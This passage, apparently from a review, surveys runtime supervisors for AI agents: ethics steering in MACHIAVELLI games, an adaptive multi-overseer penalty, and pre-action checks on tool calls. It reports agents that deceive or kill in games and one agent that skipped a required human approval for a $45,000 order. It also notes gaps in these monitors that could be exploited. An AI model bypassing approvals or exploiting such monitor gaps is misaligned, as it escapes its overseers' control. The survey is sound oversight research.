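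This approach has not yet been properly tested. Jahn and colleagues cite two proof-of-concept implementations by Dargasz, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, as evidence that it is feasible and can steer an agent's behaviour, but they give no figures for either. They still plan to measure how much the supervision reduces task performance and increases computing time, and how reliably agents follow the norms in unfamiliar situations. Dargasz's bridge simulation tested an earlier version of the design, but its agent had six possible moves, so the results don't show whether a guard can judge free text.

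### Steering agents in text games

More quantitative results exist for text-based games, where the agent reads prose but picks its action from a short list. In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues trained agents on the Jiminy Cricket games (unrelated to the Jiminy advisory module), using a classifier that recognized immoral actions. MACHIAVELLI, which followed in 2023, contains 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with more than 572,000 scenes, and labels that mark which options involve killing, deception, stealing and other violations.

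Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, trained a reinforcement-learning agent on each of ten of these games to score as many points as possible. They also trained a separate classifier for each kind of violation, using other games. During play, they mixed the two sets of probabilities:

$$\pi(a)=(1-w)\,P_{\text{game}}(a)+w\,P_{\text{ethics}}(a).$$

Suppose the agent would lie with probability 0.9 and tell the truth with probability 0.1, while the classifier gives these options 0.05 and 0.95. With $w=0.5$, the probability of lying falls to 0.475. This method makes a bad option less likely but doesn't remove it, as a filter would.

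In the table, points are a percentage of those available, and violations are relative to an agent that plays at random, which counts as 100. Each steered agent avoided one kind of violation. Each of the last two columns shows the agents steered against the kind of violation it measures, and the column for all violations shows the average across the different agents.

| Agent | Points | All violations | Killing | Deception |
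|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 162 | 142 |
| Steered, $w=0.2$ | 19.2 | 106 | 104 | 92 |
| Steered, $w=0.5$ | 15.6 | 100 | 101 | 79 |
| Steered, $w=1$ | 11.9 | 95 | 50 | 65 |
| Trained with a conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 102 | 98 |
| Steered by the true labels | 13.1 | 82 | 30 | 34 |

Steering clearly reduced violations but also greatly lowered the agent's score. At $w=0.5$ the agent lost almost half its score, and at $w=1$ it scored no better than random play. The agent "with a conscience" was trained with a classifier that subtracted a penalty from the value of harmful options. It committed about as many violations as the agent steered at $w=0.2$ but scored 44% more points. Training with penalties had a similar advantage in the small Pac-Man maze, but a steered agent needs no retraining when the norms change.

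Avoiding unethical actions probably explains only a small part of the lost points. Mujtaba and colleagues also steered the agent towards violations, and at $w=0.2$ it scored 19.3%, nearly the same as when they steered it away from them. The mixing itself is a more likely cause. In a scene where no option involves killing, the classifier for killing presumably gives all the options similar probabilities. With $w=0.2$, the agent then chooses more or less at random about a fifth of the time. A supervisor that treated the harmless options as tied and let the trained agent choose among them would avoid this loss.

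The classifiers also wouldn't work well as vetoes. The one for killing caught 94% of the options that involved killing, but its published scores imply that only about one in nine of the options it flagged involved killing. For stealing, the figure was about one in sixteen. A false alarm makes a harmless option less likely when the method only shifts probabilities, but a veto would remove that option.

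Steering against one violation can also encourage another. Agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because lying is often the milder alternative to violence in the games. Even the agent that used the true labels committed some violations, and in some scenes every available action is a violation.

With ten games, the reductions in stealing, spying and trespassing were not statistically significant. The results also provide little evidence about current language models. Mujtaba and colleagues tested a small one, LLaMA 2 7B, and instructing it to be a good person lowered its violations from 104 to 97. But it scored under 13% of the points with or without the instruction, hardly better than random play.

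### Overseers that score every option

A much stronger model played two MACHIAVELLI games in an experiment by Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave each option a utility $U(a)$ from 0 to 10 for how much it would help in the game. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also scored every option, each on a different concern: harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness or trust. The supervisor compared these scores $q_i$ with those of a cautious baseline $a_0$, the option with the fewest violations, and picked the option with the highest value of

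$$U(a)-\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{5}\bigl|q_i(a)-q_i(a_0)\bigr|.$$

The weight $\lambda$ changed during play. It rose whenever the agent committed more violations than the best option in the scene would have involved, and fell slightly after all other steps. With a target of 10%, one avoidable violation raised $\lambda$ by 0.09 and each step without one lowered it by 0.01. Each row covers ten runs of 100 steps per game.

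| Supervision | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |

The 15% target cut violations by about 40% in the first game with no visible loss of reward. In the second game, every level of supervision reduced the reward by at least a fifth.

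Overman and Bayati show that the violation rate can't stay above the target in the long run, as long as the baseline is safe and the overseers can distinguish it from other options. But the target also works as an allowance, because nine steps without a violation relax the supervisor enough to cancel out the effect of one violation, and it counts only violations the agent could have avoided. That may suit a software team that accepts a certain rate of errors, but it is an odd way to treat lying or theft.

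The penalty also uses absolute differences from the baseline. If Haiku rates the baseline 6 for preventing harm, robbing a wounded stranger 3 and bandaging the stranger's wounds 9, then robbing and bandaging receive the same penalty for that rating.

The experiment omits the comparison that would matter most for a best set, a supervisor that returns all the options tied for the fewest violations and lets Sonnet choose among them by utility. The "always the baseline" agent picked one of the tied options at random. Like that agent, the supervisor would have produced 0% avoidable violations by the experiment's own measure, and it would probably have earned more reward. The measure also depends on Sonnet, because separate calls to the same model labelled the violations, and those labels determined the baseline, the changes in $\lambda$ and the final results.

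### Checking one proposal before it happens

Outside games, supervisors for language agents mostly judge a single proposal. This is easier when the proposal is a call to a software tool, because the call has a name and a fixed set of arguments. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) defines five norms that don't depend on what the tools are called. They cover deleting or cancelling something, switching off a protection, committing money, sending data outside, and adjusting a device. Each requires an earlier approval, so for deletions the norm is

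$$\Box\,\forall a\,\bigl(\text{destructive}(a)\rightarrow\text{approved}(a)\text{ at some earlier step}\bigr).$$

A general norm may have to be tied to a particular object and period. Otherwise, permission to delete one file could also cover another. The study checked recordings of past runs, so no agent had to respond to a verdict.

Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, built AgenticRei, a logic engine that permits or refuses each tool call and refuses if no rule applies or an error occurs. It uses a hierarchy of concepts, so a ban on reading protected health information automatically covers a child's cancer records. The engine can also attach a duty to a permission, such as allowing an agent to install software if it then notifies the head of security. The agent receives this duty as text, and the system raises an alarm if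 the agent misses the deadline. Each check took less than 10 milliseconds. Joshi and colleagues tested a prototype on worked examples and didn't measure how often agents carry out such duties.

*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes an in-car assistant with a checker that repairs proposed actions. The checker works out what state the car would be in after those actions and adds any missing actions that the rules require. For example, if a rule requires closed windows while the air conditioning is on, and the assistant drafts only the command to switch on the air conditioning, the checker adds a command to close the windows. This approach suits rules with an obvious remedy, but not rules like "don't mislead the patient".

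Brady (2026), in *Springdrift*, describes a language agent that runs for weeks and screens its inputs, tool calls and outgoing messages. A language model or a fixed rule rates how far a proposal departs from what is wanted on each of $n$ features. The program multiplies each rating by the feature's importance and calculates

$$D=\frac{\sum_i \text{importance}_i\times\text{departure}_i}{25\,n},$$

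where both numbers go up to 5. Low scores pass. Higher ones go to a fixed set of rules that ranks norms on 14 levels, from ethical down to aesthetic, and decides whether to modify or reject the proposal. In one example, an email containing internal links and system details scores 64/125, or 0.51, just above the limit of 0.50 for rejection. But if the designers had listed three more features on which the email was blameless, the score would have been 64/200, or 0.32, and the email would have needed only modification. As with the count of broken norms in Pac-Man, the result depends on how somebody divided up the list.

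Brady ran the ranking rules on all 7,056 pairs of possible norms, and they produced a verdict for every pair without contradictions. This shows that the rules are consistent, but it doesn't show whether they make the agent safer. In 23 days of use by one operator, the system modified or rejected 37% of the 4,835 items it evaluated. Brady was still adjusting the thresholds at the time and doesn't report how many of these decisions were right.

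*Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) uses an instruction in the base agent's own prompt, called a "pre-action governance reasoning loop", instead of a separate supervisor. Before any important action, the agent reviews the applicable rules, from company-wide ones down to temporary ones for emergencies, and decides whether to proceed, correct itself or refer the matter to a person. In a supply-chain system, the agents made the right decision in 38 of 40 runs, and each check added 0.65 seconds on average.

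One of the two errors is worrying. The rules required human approval for orders above 10,000 dollars, and an agent tried to place one for 45,000. It referred the order to a person in nine runs out of ten, whereas a program that simply compared the two amounts would have done so every time. Bandara and colleagues report that all 19 referrals across the test were correct, but this figure doesn't account for the missed referral.

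They argue that rules inside the agent's reasoning work better in unforeseen cases than external checks do. That is plausible for norms that need interpretation, but their test didn't include an external check for comparison. A misleading input can also corrupt both the agent's proposal and its judgement of that proposal. They recommend adding a deterministic check where certainty matters, which seems right for anything as simple as a spending limit.

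In *COMPASS*, Dessureault, Iliho Manzi and colleagues (2026) use separate language-model judges to score a request on digital sovereignty, carbon emissions, legal compliance and ethics. The request must reach a threshold on all four. The authors describe the system's ability to select actions as underdeveloped, and people have not yet checked its scores.

| Design | What it judges | What it can do | Compares alternatives ethically? |
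|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | One proposed action | Allow, block, suggest another | No |
| AgenticRei | One tool call or message | Permit, perhaps with a duty, or refuse | No |
| In-car checker | One draft | Add missing actions, flag excessive ones | No |
| Springdrift | One input, tool call or message | Accept, modify, reject | No |
| Pre-action loop | The agent's own intention | Proceed, correct, refer to a person | No |
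| COMPASS | One request | Score against four thresholds | No |
| Steering by classifiers | All listed options | Change their probabilities | Yes |
| Five overseers | All listed options | Penalize differences from a baseline | Yes |

The two designs that compare alternatives already had a list of them. For free text, a supervisor could create a list by having the base agent write several drafts. Overman and Bayati's method allows this if the list always includes a cautious default, such as declining to act. The best set would contain the best of the drafts, but they may all be bad, so the supervisor would still need a norm that can reject all of them. With five drafts and five overseers, every reply would also require 25 evaluations.
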